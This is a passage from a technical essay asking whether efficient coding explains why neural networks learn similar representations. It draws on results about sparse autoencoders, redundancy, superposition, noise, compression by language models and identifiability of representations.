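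The way an autoencoder enforces sparsity also matters. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent:

| Sparsity method | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity (L1) | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Penalty on total activity (L1) | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
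| Keep only the k largest (TopK) | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Keep only the k largest (TopK) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Within each method, allowing more active features improves the reconstruction but makes the features less reproducible, as one would expect if sparsity narrows the choice. The method also matters. The autoencoders in the second and third rows preserve almost the same amount of information, but the L1 features are much more stable, even though the L1 autoencoder uses nearly three times as many at once. Longer training does not remove the instability. With TopK, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent after ten billion words and word fragments.

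The unstable features matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of stable features and sets of unstable ones four times as large, to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Deleting the stable features harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments, while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related meanings. Stability also depends on what GPT-2 has learned. On a copy with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, even though automatic tools still produced plausible descriptions of the features.

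Features that do not reappear individually from run to run still span nearly the same directions as a group, and they span fewer directions than the stable features do. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Different runs almost always found the other 80. They usually found the plane too, but a given direction within it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Linear independent component analysis likewise cannot identify the individual directions of two Gaussian sources within the plane they span.

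## Whether trained networks preserve information and reduce redundancy

Efficient coding can explain why networks learn similar representations only if their codes are efficient, which is the argument's second premise. Much of the evidence suggests that they are not. Common training methods reward networks for discarding information, and many units in wide layers duplicate information that other units carry. But some of that redundancy may be useful, and Barlow later revised the principle to allow for it.

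### Information that training discards

An image classifier only has to identify a photograph's category. After long training, its last layer before the output can approach neural collapse, a state in which all photographs of a category have the same representation. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* that a fully collapsed layer needs only enough information to tell the categories apart. For the 1,000 categories of the usual ImageNet training set, that is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits per photograph. Real classifiers also keep details that the original categories don't require, which is why researchers can routinely reuse these layers for other tasks, such as telling 102 kinds of flower apart.

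Many networks trained without labels lose information too. Contrastive learning uses positive pairs, which are two inputs treated as views of the same thing. It trains the network to give the inputs in a positive pair similar representations and to make other representations dissimilar. If the two views are crops of one photograph with altered colours, the network does better by ignoring the colours. Likewise, training on a picture and its caption favours the information they share.

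In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow called this selective coding and distinguished it from redundancy reduction, which loses no information. He accepted that real senses also code selectively. A classifier discards information, so by this definition its code is not efficient, however little redundancy its units have.

Networks can learn similar representations even if they lose information. Two classifiers trained on the same categories would plausibly discard the same information. A vision network and a language model may even become more similar if the first discards details such as wood grain and the second discards the exact wording of captions. But the similarity is then explained by whatever determines which information they discard, and efficient coding doesn't determine that.

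### Different errors, different codes

Bialek and colleagues make the same complaint about efficient coding in animals. Shannon deliberately left the meaning of messages out of information theory, so the theory treats all bits as equally valuable, but an animal needs some bits far more than others.

Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy codes, fills this gap with a measure of error. It gives the fewest bits that can keep the average error below a chosen level. Suppose a scene has two independent features, the shape of an object and the brightness of its background, and each is a number that follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. With r bits, the smallest possible average squared error for such a number is 2^(−2r). If a system counts errors in shape 16 times as heavily as errors in brightness, and has R bits in total, its best code minimises

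16 · 2^(−2r₁) + 2^(−2r₂), where r₁ + r₂ = R

A second system counts errors in brightness 16 times as heavily. They should divide their bits like this:

| Total bits | First system (shape, brightness) | Second system (shape, brightness) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| 3 | 2.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| 10 | 6, 4 | 4, 6 |

With one or two bits, each code is the best possible for its system, but the codes have nothing in common and their CKA is zero. With more bits, both systems keep both features, which fits Huh and colleagues' claim that larger networks agree more. But details that don't affect the category don't affect a classifier's error, so keeping them doesn't reduce that error, however many bits are available.

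Bialek and colleagues propose that the valuable bits are those that predict the future, since an action can only pay off later. The best representation Z then maximises

I(Z; future) − λ I(Z; past)

where λ sets the price of each bit kept about the past. For a fluctuating signal hidden in noise, they show that this amounts to filtering out the noise as well as possible. The proposal makes efficient coding more definite, but it also ties the code to what the system has to predict. A network that predicts video frames and one that predicts words would keep the same information only if the same features of the world were useful for both.

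### How much two modalities have in common

Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) directly varied how much information two inputs shared in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*. They made pairs of artificial inputs out of binary features, some of which appeared in both inputs and some in only one. The label always depended on eight features, and they varied how many of the eight were unique to one input, from none to all. Two networks learned separately to predict the label, one from each input. The highest CKA the two networks reached fell as the number of unique features rose.

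They also varied how much the two modalities differed in form by passing the second input through an extra network that scrambled it, assuming that this lost no information. When the two inputs shared most of their relevant information, using a deeper network on the scrambled side raised the agreement, apparently by undoing the scrambling. When much of the information was unique to one input or the other, extra depth still improved the predictions but no longer reliably raised the agreement.

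The researchers then repeated Huh and colleagues' test on the Wikipedia pictures and captions, after deleting some of the captions' characters and replacing some of the pictures' pixels with noise. Agreement between vision networks and language models fell again. This is weaker evidence, because deleting characters removes shared information without giving the caption any information of its own. It also gives the language model damaged text of a kind that was rare in its training data.

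Their last experiment used real datasets with two or three modalities. When pictures of digits were paired with recordings of people saying them, networks that performed better also agreed more with the other modality. The correlation between performance and agreement was 0.94 for vision and 0.97 for sound. On a dataset of opinion videos, where networks judged sentiment, all six of these correlations were negative, from −0.15 to −0.37.

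A handwritten seven and a spoken "seven" have almost nothing in common except which of ten digits they are, which is at most 3.3 bits of information. Codes that preserved the details of the handwriting and the voice would look quite different. The networks learn similar representations because their shared task leads them to discard nearly everything except the digit's identity, so in this case the similarity comes from losing information.

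### Units that repeat one another

To test for redundancy between units, Nanda and colleagues deleted units at random from the last layer before the output and trained a linear classifier on the rest. In ResNet50, an image classifier with 2,048 units in this layer, a random fifth of the units came within 5 per cent of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. How many units they could delete depended on the network and the test. This table gives the share they could remove while keeping 90 per cent of the full layer's accuracy:

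| Network | Units in the layer | Ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 102 kinds of flower |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 20% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% |

An easy test can exaggerate redundancy, because a small set of units may be enough for the test even if it has lost a lot of other information. Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing kernels. They drew two random sets, each with a fifth of ResNet50's units, and found a CKA of about 0.8 between them. If the units had been uncorrelated with equal variance, the sets would have matched only through the units they shared, and CKA would have been about 0.2. This is strong evidence that the layer is far from whitened, and it counts against efficient coding in its original form.

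The redundancy seems to come mostly from the layer's width. A ResNet50 retrained with only eight units in this layer needed more than 90 per cent of them to come close to full accuracy. Networks may therefore be redundant only when they have capacity to spare. Mildly penalizing correlations between units during training had almost no effect on how many units were dispensable.

How variance is spread over directions gives another measure. Bi, Zhu and Calhoun (2025), in *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization*, take each principal direction's share pᵢ of the total variance and compute an effective number of directions,

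r = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The spectral redundancy of a code with D units is 1 − r/D. It is zero for a whitened code and close to 1 when nearly all the variance lies along one direction. If the variance of a four-unit code is split 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent among four directions, r is about 2.6 and the spectral redundancy is 0.36.

In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, a large enough random set of k units did about as well as the k strongest principal directions. This suggests that the useful variation was concentrated in relatively few directions, each spread across many units. Uneven variance by itself is weaker evidence of waste than correlation between units, because independent units can also have unequal variances, but it does affect the kernel.

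Bi and colleagues also dispute that less redundancy is better. They report that masked autoencoders, which are trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture, generalise best at an intermediate level of redundancy. If so, a network can improve at its task by moving away from a whitened code.

Some older evidence points the other way. In *Learning Structures for Deep Neural Networks*, written in 2014, Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2021) compared randomly generated network structures on CIFAR-10 and found that those whose features had higher entropy classified the pictures better. They measured accuracy on the training pictures, so the result concerns fitting rather than generalisation. The paper also shows that one layer can't remove all the redundancy, because removing the simple kind exposes redundancy between larger structures. Pixels more than about ten positions apart were nearly independent,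 but once the researchers replaced each pixel with the direction of the edge there, dependence extended much further.

### Features that share units

A network in superposition represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed this in small artificial networks in 2022. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) derives upper and lower bounds on the information lost in such networks. The bounds are tight when features are very sparse.

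Suppose four independent features are each present in 1 per cent of inputs, and a network has only two units. The first unit can go up by one for feature 1 and down by one for feature 2, and the second can do the same for features 3 and 4. This encoding fails only when both features of a pair are present and cancel out, which happens once in 10,000 inputs for each pair. The two units carry 99 per cent of the information in the four features. If each feature were present in half of the inputs, they would carry only 75 per cent.

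This code is excellent by the standards of efficient coding, because its units are independent and have equal variance, and it loses almost no information. It therefore supports the view that networks code efficiently, and Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) interpret superposition this way in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. To measure superposition, they trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activity and calculated each feature's share of the total activity. They then computed the effective number of features from those shares, using the same exponential formula that Bi and colleagues apply to variance, and divided it by the number of units to get the degree of superposition.

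In artificial networks whose true features were known, the measure's correlation with the correct answer was 0.94. Networks trained on algorithmic tasks, whose inputs are not sparse, had no more than about one effective feature per unit. In the small language model Pythia-70M, the number of effective features peaked in early layers and then declined. These results suggest that networks compress when the statistics of their inputs make it easy. But the measure depends on features found by sparse autoencoders, which differ between training runs, and the number of equally active features only roughly indicates how many units are needed to carry them.

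Networks can superpose features in many ways. A second network might pair feature 1 with 3 and feature 2 with 4. Its code is as efficient as the first network's, but the CKA between them is only 0.5. An input with feature 1 and an input with feature 2 have opposite representations in the first network and perpendicular ones in the second. Both codes are linear and whitened, so this is another case where limited capacity prevents the match that whitening would otherwise guarantee.

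Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derive the general result. If z holds n independent features of equal variance, and a network with m units represents them as y = Az, the similarity between two inputs is

yᵢᵀyⱼ = zᵢᵀAᵀAzⱼ

The kernel therefore depends on both the features and the overlaps between their directions, AᵀA. If two networks have identical features but random, unrelated feature directions, their CKA is about m/n when the number of units, m, is much smaller than the number of features, n. With 1,000 units and 10,000 features, CKA is roughly 0.1.

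Compression need not lose much information. If only k of n features are active at a time, mathematical results on sparse signals guarantee that all k can be recovered from about k ln(n/k) units, times a modest constant. For 50 active features out of 10,000, k ln(n/k) is about 265. However, Liu and colleagues confirmed by simulation that two heavily compressed networks with the same features can score lower on CKA than two less compressed networks that share only some features.

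Random directions are the worst case, since networks with similar architecture and training may pack their features in similar ways. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained compressing networks from different starting points. Agreement between the networks' raw activity still fell with compression, but the recovered features matched almost perfectly. For real vision networks, both their paper and *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) found that agreement was generally higher between sparse-autoencoder features than between raw units.

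Superposition thus supports the second premise, because it suggests that networks compress sparse features efficiently, but it undermines the third, because efficient compression can leave the kernel undetermined. Defenders of convergence could reply that networks may share more features than their kernels indicate. Their claim would then be about features, and they would have to explain why efficient coding leads separate networks to find the same ones.

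### Barlow's revision

Barlow gave up on compression partly because of anatomy. The two human optic nerves together have just over two million fibres, but the primary visual cortex alone has about a billion neurons. Information can't be created on the way, so unless nearly all of these neurons are almost always silent, the cortex has more capacity for the same information, and redundancy must increase. Barlow had hoped that the neurons were silent enough to save the original hypothesis, but concluded that there was no convincing evidence that they were.

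Barlow also came to think that compressed codes would be bad for learning. An animal has to estimate how often things happen, such as how often a certain rustle comes before a predator. In a compressed code, each neuron is active for many different inputs, so a count based on the activity of one or even several neurons includes occurrences of things other than the rustle. Ten on-or-off neurons can give 1,000 situations different codes, but in the simplest model he cites, reliably counting how often each situation occurs takes about 1,000 neurons.

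In the revised view, redundancy is a source of knowledge. If two signals usually occur together, that is a fact about the world, and an animal that learns it can predict one from the other. Barlow proposed that a code should make hidden redundancy obvious instead of removing it. Replacing B with D in the earlier two-unit example does this. D is on only when A and B disagree, so how rarely it is on shows how often they agree. If all the units are also independent, the frequency of any combination is the product of their individual frequencies.

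The revision makes efficient coding easier to reconcile with wide networks, since it no longer limits the number of units. The correlated units that Nanda and colleagues found still conflict with it, because their redundancy is hidden in their joint activity. The revision also makes the principle less useful for predicting convergence, because it implies that two systems with different needs should have different codes. Barlow wrote that the best code "depends enormously on the use that is to be made of it", and asked for little overlap only between inputs that an animal needs to distinguish.

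### Redundancy as protection against noise and damage

Redundancy also protects a code from errors caused by noise. Atick noted that removing all of it is a mistake when there is noise, because redundancy distinguishes signal from noise. Readers can easily correct a misprint in a newspaper because the surrounding letters make it improbable. If every string of letters were an equally likely word, they would have no way to detect the misprint.

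A small calculation shows when repetition pays. Let two independent signals have variances of 9 and 1, and let two units each transmit one signal, rescaled to a variance of 1, with independent noise added. The units can carry one signal each, or both can carry the stronger one. The best linear reconstruction leaves these errors, as a share of the total variance:

| | One signal each | Both carry the stronger signal |
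|---|---|---|
| Noise variance 0.1 | 9% | 14% |
| Noise variance 1 | 50% | 40% |
| Noise variance 1, first unit destroyed | 95% | 55% |

The code without redundancy is better when there is little noise, but with more noise, reading the important signal twice is better than reading each signal once. Repetition helps most when a unit fails.

Doi and Lewicki (2014), in *A Simple Model of Optimal Population Coding for Sensory Systems*, did this calculation for a model retina. The eye's optics blur an image, the receptors add noise, and output cells with limited precision each transmit a weighted sum of the receptors' readings. With receptor noise as strong as the signal and one output cell per receptor, as in the centre of the retina, the best linear reconstruction from a whitened code had an error of 82.0 per cent. The receptors' blurred, noisy image had an error of 73.0 per cent. Whitening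 had amplified fine detail that was mostly noise. The best code, which keeps some redundancy, reduced the error to 31.4 per cent.

Whitening did much better with one output cell for every 16 receptors, as in the outer retina. Its error was then 42.9 per cent, compared with 38.3 per cent for the best code. So redundancy reduction works well when output cells are scarce, but poorly when they are plentiful and the input is noisy.

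When only the output cells are noisy, the best code whitens the input halfway, so a frequency with 100 times the variance of another in the input has about 10 times its variance in the code. Half-whitening breaks the match that full whitening gives two linearly related modalities, because the matrix relating their inputs does not cancel from the half-whitened kernel, which is roughly xᵀΣ^(−1/2)y. In the earlier two-sensor example, the cosine between the two test inputs is 0 in the first modality's half-whitened code and 0.64 in the second's, even though each code is the best for reconstructing its own sensors' readings.

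The best code also depends on where the noise enters, which Röth, Shao and Gjorgjieva (2021) study for populations of nonlinear neurons in *Efficient population coding depends on stimulus convergence and source of noise*. Correlations between neurons can raise, lower or leave unchanged the information the neurons carry, according to the review *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*. The effect depends mainly on whether the neurons' noise is correlated in the same direction as their responses to the stimulus. In *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons*, Azeredo da Silveira and Berry (2014) calculate that realistic positive correlations among a few tens of neurons can make errors in telling stimuli apart many orders of magnitude rarer.

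This defence of redundancy fits brains better than artificial networks, whose units usually have no noise after training. Some results do fit it. Nanda and colleagues found more redundancy in networks trained to withstand adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to a picture designed to cause mistakes. In one such network, a random tenth of the units had a CKA above 0.9 with the whole layer, whereas uncorrelated units of equal variance would have a CKA of 0.32. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, ought to have a similar effect, but its strength made almost no difference to the redundancy they measured. Noise therefore explains at most part of the redundancy in trained networks.

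### A visual hierarchy built from efficient coding

The strongest positive evidence comes from a network trained without a task. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* describes an 11-layer vision network whose learned weights come only from the statistics of its inputs. Each layer applies nine fixed filters, eight for edges at different angles and one for coarse brightness, and then combines the results. The researchers learned these combinations one layer at a time, without labels or backpropagation. For each layer, they passed photographs through the layers already built, averaged each filter's response over each photograph, and kept the principal components with the most variance.

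After training on 10,000 photographs, early layers responded to edges and colours, and late layers to textures, shapes and some objects. The researchers then tested whether people could recognise what the last layer's units responded to. They showed participants 24 pictures from one extreme of a unit's range, followed by two other sets, one from each extreme, and asked which set matched the first. Guessing would be right half the time.

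| Network | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% |
| Principal components in the last layer only | 60% |
| Principal components in every layer | 87% |
| Trained with labels on about a million photographs | 96% |

The low score in the second row shows that the advantage comes from applying the principle at every stage. People also recognised what a unit responded to somewhat faster when the unit had more variance (rank correlation 0.37).

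The researchers then compared the network with the human visual cortex, using brain scans of eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs. For each small region of the scan, they fitted a weighted sum of a layer's units to the brain activity for about 9,000 photographs and tested its predictions on about 1,000 others. When trained on only 1,000 photographs, the efficient-coding network predicted activity in higher visual areas much better than an untrained one. Further training with labels improved the later layers, and the resulting network also outperformed one trained with labels alone. With 10,000 training photographs, it no longer had an advantage over the network trained with labels alone.

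Applying principal component analysis layer by layer can produce features that people recognise and that resemble the brain's, from very little data. The researchers say this is not sufficient, because classifying images and predicting brain activity well still required labels. Much of the structure was also built in, since the edge filters were fixed and the network learned only how to combine them.

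This work has further limits as evidence for the efficient-coding argument. Keeping only the strongest components discards information and leaves the variances of those components unequal. The researchers justify this with a theory that early vision should whiten its input, while later stages should devote most resources to what varies most because they have to estimate complex features from few examples. Both rules are versions of efficient coding, but they give different kernels. The comparison with the brain doesn't test kernels either, because the weighted sums it uses can stretch the network's representation in any direction.

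The network has the unique solution that the argument requires, because principal components are the same in every run on the same photographs, apart from their signs, as long as no two have equal variance. The researchers chose them over independent component analysis partly because that method's results depend on its starting point. They also report that networks built from different random sets of photographs predicted brain activity about equally well. But ordinary networks learn their filters and combinations together, by gradient descent on a task, and nothing in that procedure makes each layer keep its principal components.

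## Why compressing data equally well does not fix the internal code

Language models that assign the same probabilities to text compress it equally well, but they can represent their inputs very differently. This weakens a possible defence of the efficient-coding argument. Nobody trains language models to remove redundancy, but training them to predict text amounts to training them to compress it, so perhaps they become efficient coders anyway. The link between prediction and compression is exact, but it concerns only the probabilities that a model assigns.

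### From prediction to bits

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment). Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns these probabilities into bits. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the piece for the token that actually comes next, divides that piece in the same way for the following token, and repeats this until the text ends. A binary fraction that identifies the final piece encodes the whole text, and anyone with the same model can decode it by repeating the divisions.

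Suppose a text has two tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 1/2 and assigns it the interval from 0 to 0.5. It gives the second a probability of 1/4 and assigns it the top quarter of that interval, from 0.375 to 0.5. The numbers in this smaller interval are exactly those whose binary expansion begins 0.011, so the code is 011. The code uses one bit for the first token and two for the second. A model that gave the second token a probability of 1/2 instead would need only two bits in total.

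In general, a token with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, and the code for a text x₁, …, xₙ is at most two bits longer than

L = Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Language models are trained to minimise this same sum, apart from the base of the logarithm. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes ordinary language-model training as optimising for maximum compression.

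If text follows the distribution p and a model predicts q, the average code length is H(p) + KL(p‖q). The entropy H(p) is the same for every model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average number of extra bits that the model's errors add, and it is zero only when q equals p. Two imperfect models can have the same average code length and still make different predictions, because different errors can add the same number of bits.

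Some evidence supports the defence. In Huh and colleagues' test, the language models that predicted web text best, and so compressed it best, were generally the ones that best matched vision networks. But training models to predict text is not an especially direct way to produce such a match, and *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* uses it as the baseline to improve on.

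Delétang and colleagues also used language models to compress other kinds of data. Chinchilla 70B, trained mainly on text, compressed small greyscale patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their size and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the patches to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, designed for sound, compressed the speech to 30.3 per cent. These rates can't show that text and pictures share a code in the model, because gzip, a standard program that learns no representation from training, also compressed the patches, to 68.6 per cent. A model that compresses text well may still compress pictures badly. A small network trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia text to 17 per cent of its size but more than doubled the size of the pictures.

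### Short descriptions and redundant units

"Code" can mean the string of bits that the arithmetic coder produces or, in the efficient-coding argument, the activity of the network's units, which nobody transmits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that compression performance depends almost entirely on the quality of the model's predictive distribution. Any change inside the network that preserves its predicted probabilities therefore keeps every code length the same.

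*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes two ways to add redundancy to a network without changing its predictions. We can duplicate a hidden unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, so that together they have the same effect as the original. If we do this to every unit in a layer that had no redundancy, half of the layer's capacity is wasted, yet the network compresses every text to exactly the same number of bits. We can also add units with outgoing weights of zero. These can respond to anything, and if they are active enough they will dominate the kernel, but they never affect a prediction.

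A perfectly whitened last layer does not guarantee good compression either. A network with such a layer will compress badly if we shuffle its output vectors among the words.

One could object that a full description of the data must include the model. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) adds the complexity of the model to the code length of the data. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its size, but the total rose to 1,409 per cent when Delétang and colleagues included the model, at two bytes per parameter. When the model is counted this way, duplicate units do add to the total length.

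But the added code length comes from parameters rather than redundant activity, and a network can rearrange its representation without using any more parameters. In prequential coding, another standard way to measure code length, sender and receiver both train the model as the data arrive. The code length then includes the training program but not the trained weights, so duplicate units add almost nothing to it.

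### The same predictions from different representations

The last step of a language model shows the freedom most clearly. As in the earlier discussion of labels, let η(x) be the last representation of the text so far and t(y) the vector for a possible next word y. The model's probabilities are

p(y | x) = exp(η(x)·t(y)) / Σ exp(η(x)·t(y′))

where the sum runs over all words y′. Now multiply every η(x) by an invertible matrix G and every t(y) by the inverse transpose G⁻ᵀ. The scores do not change, because

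(Gη)ᵀ(G⁻ᵀt) = ηᵀGᵀG⁻ᵀt = ηᵀt

Every probability and every code length therefore stays the same. But the kernel changes from η(x)ᵀη(x′) to η(x)ᵀGᵀGη(x′), and these are equal only if G acts as a rotation on the representations.

For a case in two dimensions, take three words with output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let G = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], which slides each point sideways by twice its height. The output vectors become (1, −2), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Here are three texts in both models:

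| Text | First model | Second model | Probabilities of the three words in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 |
| b | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| c | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 |

If the first word follows text a, both models encode it in 0.80 bits. But in the first model, a is at a distance of 1 from b and 2.24 from c, while in the second it is 2.24 from b and 1 from c. All three texts have a different nearest neighbour in the second model, so the neighbour score with k = 1 is zero, and the CKA is only 0.37.

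Whitening both representations would remove this disagreement, but training does not favor whitening, because the loss is the same for the whitened version as for every other version.

As the discussion of labels noted, models with identical predictions still match up to an invertible linear map. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, set out the conditions. Let two such models have M units each in the last layer. The differences between words' scores are the same in both, so for any word y and a fixed reference word y₀,

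η(x)·(t(y) − t(y₀)) = η′(x)·(t′(y) − t′(y₀))

Choose M words for which the differences t(y) − t(y₀) are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a matrix L, with L′ for the other model. Then Lᵀη(x) = L′ᵀη′(x), and so

η(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀη′(x)

The same matrix works for every text, so a linear map relates the two representations. The map is invertible if the representations vary in all M dimensions, as the output vectors do. This requirement is called the diversity condition, and meeting it requires more tokens in the vocabulary than units in the layer. Language models usually have enough tokens. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 and far fewer units in its last layer.

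Without the diversity condition, even this match can fail. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that identical predictions then guarantee a linear match only for the part of each representation that affects the scores. The result also covers models of different widths. For example, if a model has three units but its output vectors differ only within a plane, the coordinate perpendicular to that plane can be any function of the text. That coordinate can dominate the distances between texts without changing any prediction.

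Marconato and colleagues also show that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. For example, if a flat boundary can separate the representations of English texts from the rest in one of these models, the same is possible in all of them. This helps researchers who use linear classifiers to read information from a model's activity, but the distances between representations, and which ones are neighbours, can still differ from model to model.

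### Freedom in the hidden layers

Earlier layers, which these theorems do not cover, have at least as much freedom, because later layers can compensate for changes in them. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the output is W₂W₁x, and replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible Q. Braun and colleagues used this kind of freedom to arrange the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still did its task perfectly.

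They then did something similar to a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. Its representations of 1,024 digits formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted label for every training example stayed the same. The researchers searched for these solutions deliberately, so the result is evidence that a task allows such representations, but not that ordinary training produces them.

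Braun and colleagues also found that, in the linear case, requiring robustness to noise in the weights removes the freedom. It selects the solutions that minimise the combined size of the hidden activity and the output weights, and these solutions all have the same kernel. Minimising the size of all the weights also determines the kernel, though generally a different one. Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs don't remove the freedom.

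Minimizing the weights leads to a different code from the one efficient coding predicts. Suppose the inputs are white, and let the columns of V be the input directions that matter for the task and S hold how strongly the output depends on each. The solution with the smallest weights has the kernel xᵀVSVᵀy, which gives more weight to the directions the output depends on most. A whitened hidden layer that keeps the same directions has the kernel xᵀVVᵀy, which weights them equally. If training favours small weights, which is one form of the simplicity bias that Huh and colleagues discuss, it could lead networks trained on the same task to similar representations without making their units efficient.

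### Nearly identical predictions

Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, so the positive theorem is useful only if it still holds when predictions differ slightly. Nielsen and colleagues proved that it does not if we measure the difference in bits. Two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have representations that are far from linear transformations of each other.

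KL divergence allows this because answers that are nearly impossible contribute almost nothing to it. Suppose that, for some photograph, one model gives "truck" a probability of just under 0.999, "horse" one in a thousand and "ship" one in a million. A second model swaps the last two. If the first model is right, encoding the answer with the second takes only a hundredth of a bit more per photograph. But the score of "horse" relative to "ship" is 6.9 in the first model and −6.9 in the second, and these scores depend directly on where the representations lie.

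The construction in the proof uses this. Each input's representation lies near the output vector of its correct label, so the inputs form one cluster per label. In the second model, whole clusters are in different places, along with their output vectors. Every input keeps the same angle to its own label's vector, but the clusters have new neighbours. Lengthening all the output vectors then makes the wrong answers less and less probable in both models without moving the representations.

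Nielsen and colleagues simulated such pairs and measured their similarity by mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two representations exactly. As the length of the output vectors grew from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the correlation never exceeded 0.001.

They also found rearranged clusters in normally trained networks. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10's ten categories, with only two units in the last representation. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another they lay between the cars and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between them was only 0.55.

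This experiment shows that two networks can compress the labels equally well and still organise the pictures differently. It doesn't show that nearly identical predictions can go with different representations, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, almost as large as the loss. The layer also had only two units, so the ten clusters had to line up around a circle, which they can do in 181,440 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections. A wider layer has more room to put a category near everything it resembles.

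Larger networks may also avoid the problem in practice. In a simpler classification task, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units and a final representation of two units. The wider networks had more similar representations, and their predictions were closer by a stricter measure that also accounts for unlikely answers. The researchers proved that closeness by this measure does limit how much the representations can differ. The predictions of the classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 differed too much for this guarantee to apply.

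A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, gives a simpler measure, the distance between two models' scores. If this distance is small enough, a linear map must approximately relate the representations. A small KL divergence ensures a small distance only when no answer is too improbable. If every probability is at least τ, the squared distance is at most

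(4 (ln τ)² / τ) · KL

With 50,000 words, τ can be at most 1/50,000, and even then the factor in front of the KL divergence is about 23 million. Two language models would have to agree almost perfectly for this bound to be informative about their representations.

The follow-up tested the difference by training "student" networks to match either a "teacher" network's scores or its probabilities, using the KL divergence for the latter. On artificial data with seven labels, all the students were 99.9 per cent accurate, but their mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.999 when they had matched scores and only 0.58 when they had matched probabilities. On photographs in 100 categories, the correlations were about 0.77 and 0.52.

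The artificial comparison is partly confounded, because the students trained on scores also reached a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it. Some of their advantage may therefore come from imitating the teacher better overall. Even so, near-perfect accuracy did not produce matching representations.

All of these results concern linear matches, but the representations of the image classifiers that Kapoor and colleagues compared nearly matched after only a rotation. The number of bits alone cannot explain this closer agreement.

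### Agreement about content

It is easier to guarantee that two systems keep the same information than that they arrange it in the same way. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two observers who make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain the observations with different hidden variables. X₁ and X₂ must be independent once either observer's variable is known. The first observer wants a guarantee that the second observer's variable determines the first's, whatever variable the second uses.

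Wentworth and Lorell prove that this guarantee holds exactly when the first observer's variable can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The condition is necessary because the second observer could use either X₁ or X₂ as the hidden variable. It is sufficient because anything that each observation reveals on its own must also be present in whatever connects them. For example, two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature and are otherwise independent, so every complete explanation of how the parts are related has to include the temperature.

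Such variables do not always exist, although the theorem holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. The theorem also guarantees only that the observers' variables contain the same information. For example, one observer could record the temperature and the other its cube. Each value can be calculated from the other, but the distance between hot and cold is different.

The strongest case for compression as the cause of convergence, Dittrich and Kinne's Compression Efficiency Principle, is also about content. They consider systems that make predictions in many environments, where some correlations are stable and others are not. A system that relies on an unstable correlation needs extra bits, which they call an "exception tax", whenever the correlation changes. In the long run, the shortest descriptions are therefore those that use stable regularities.

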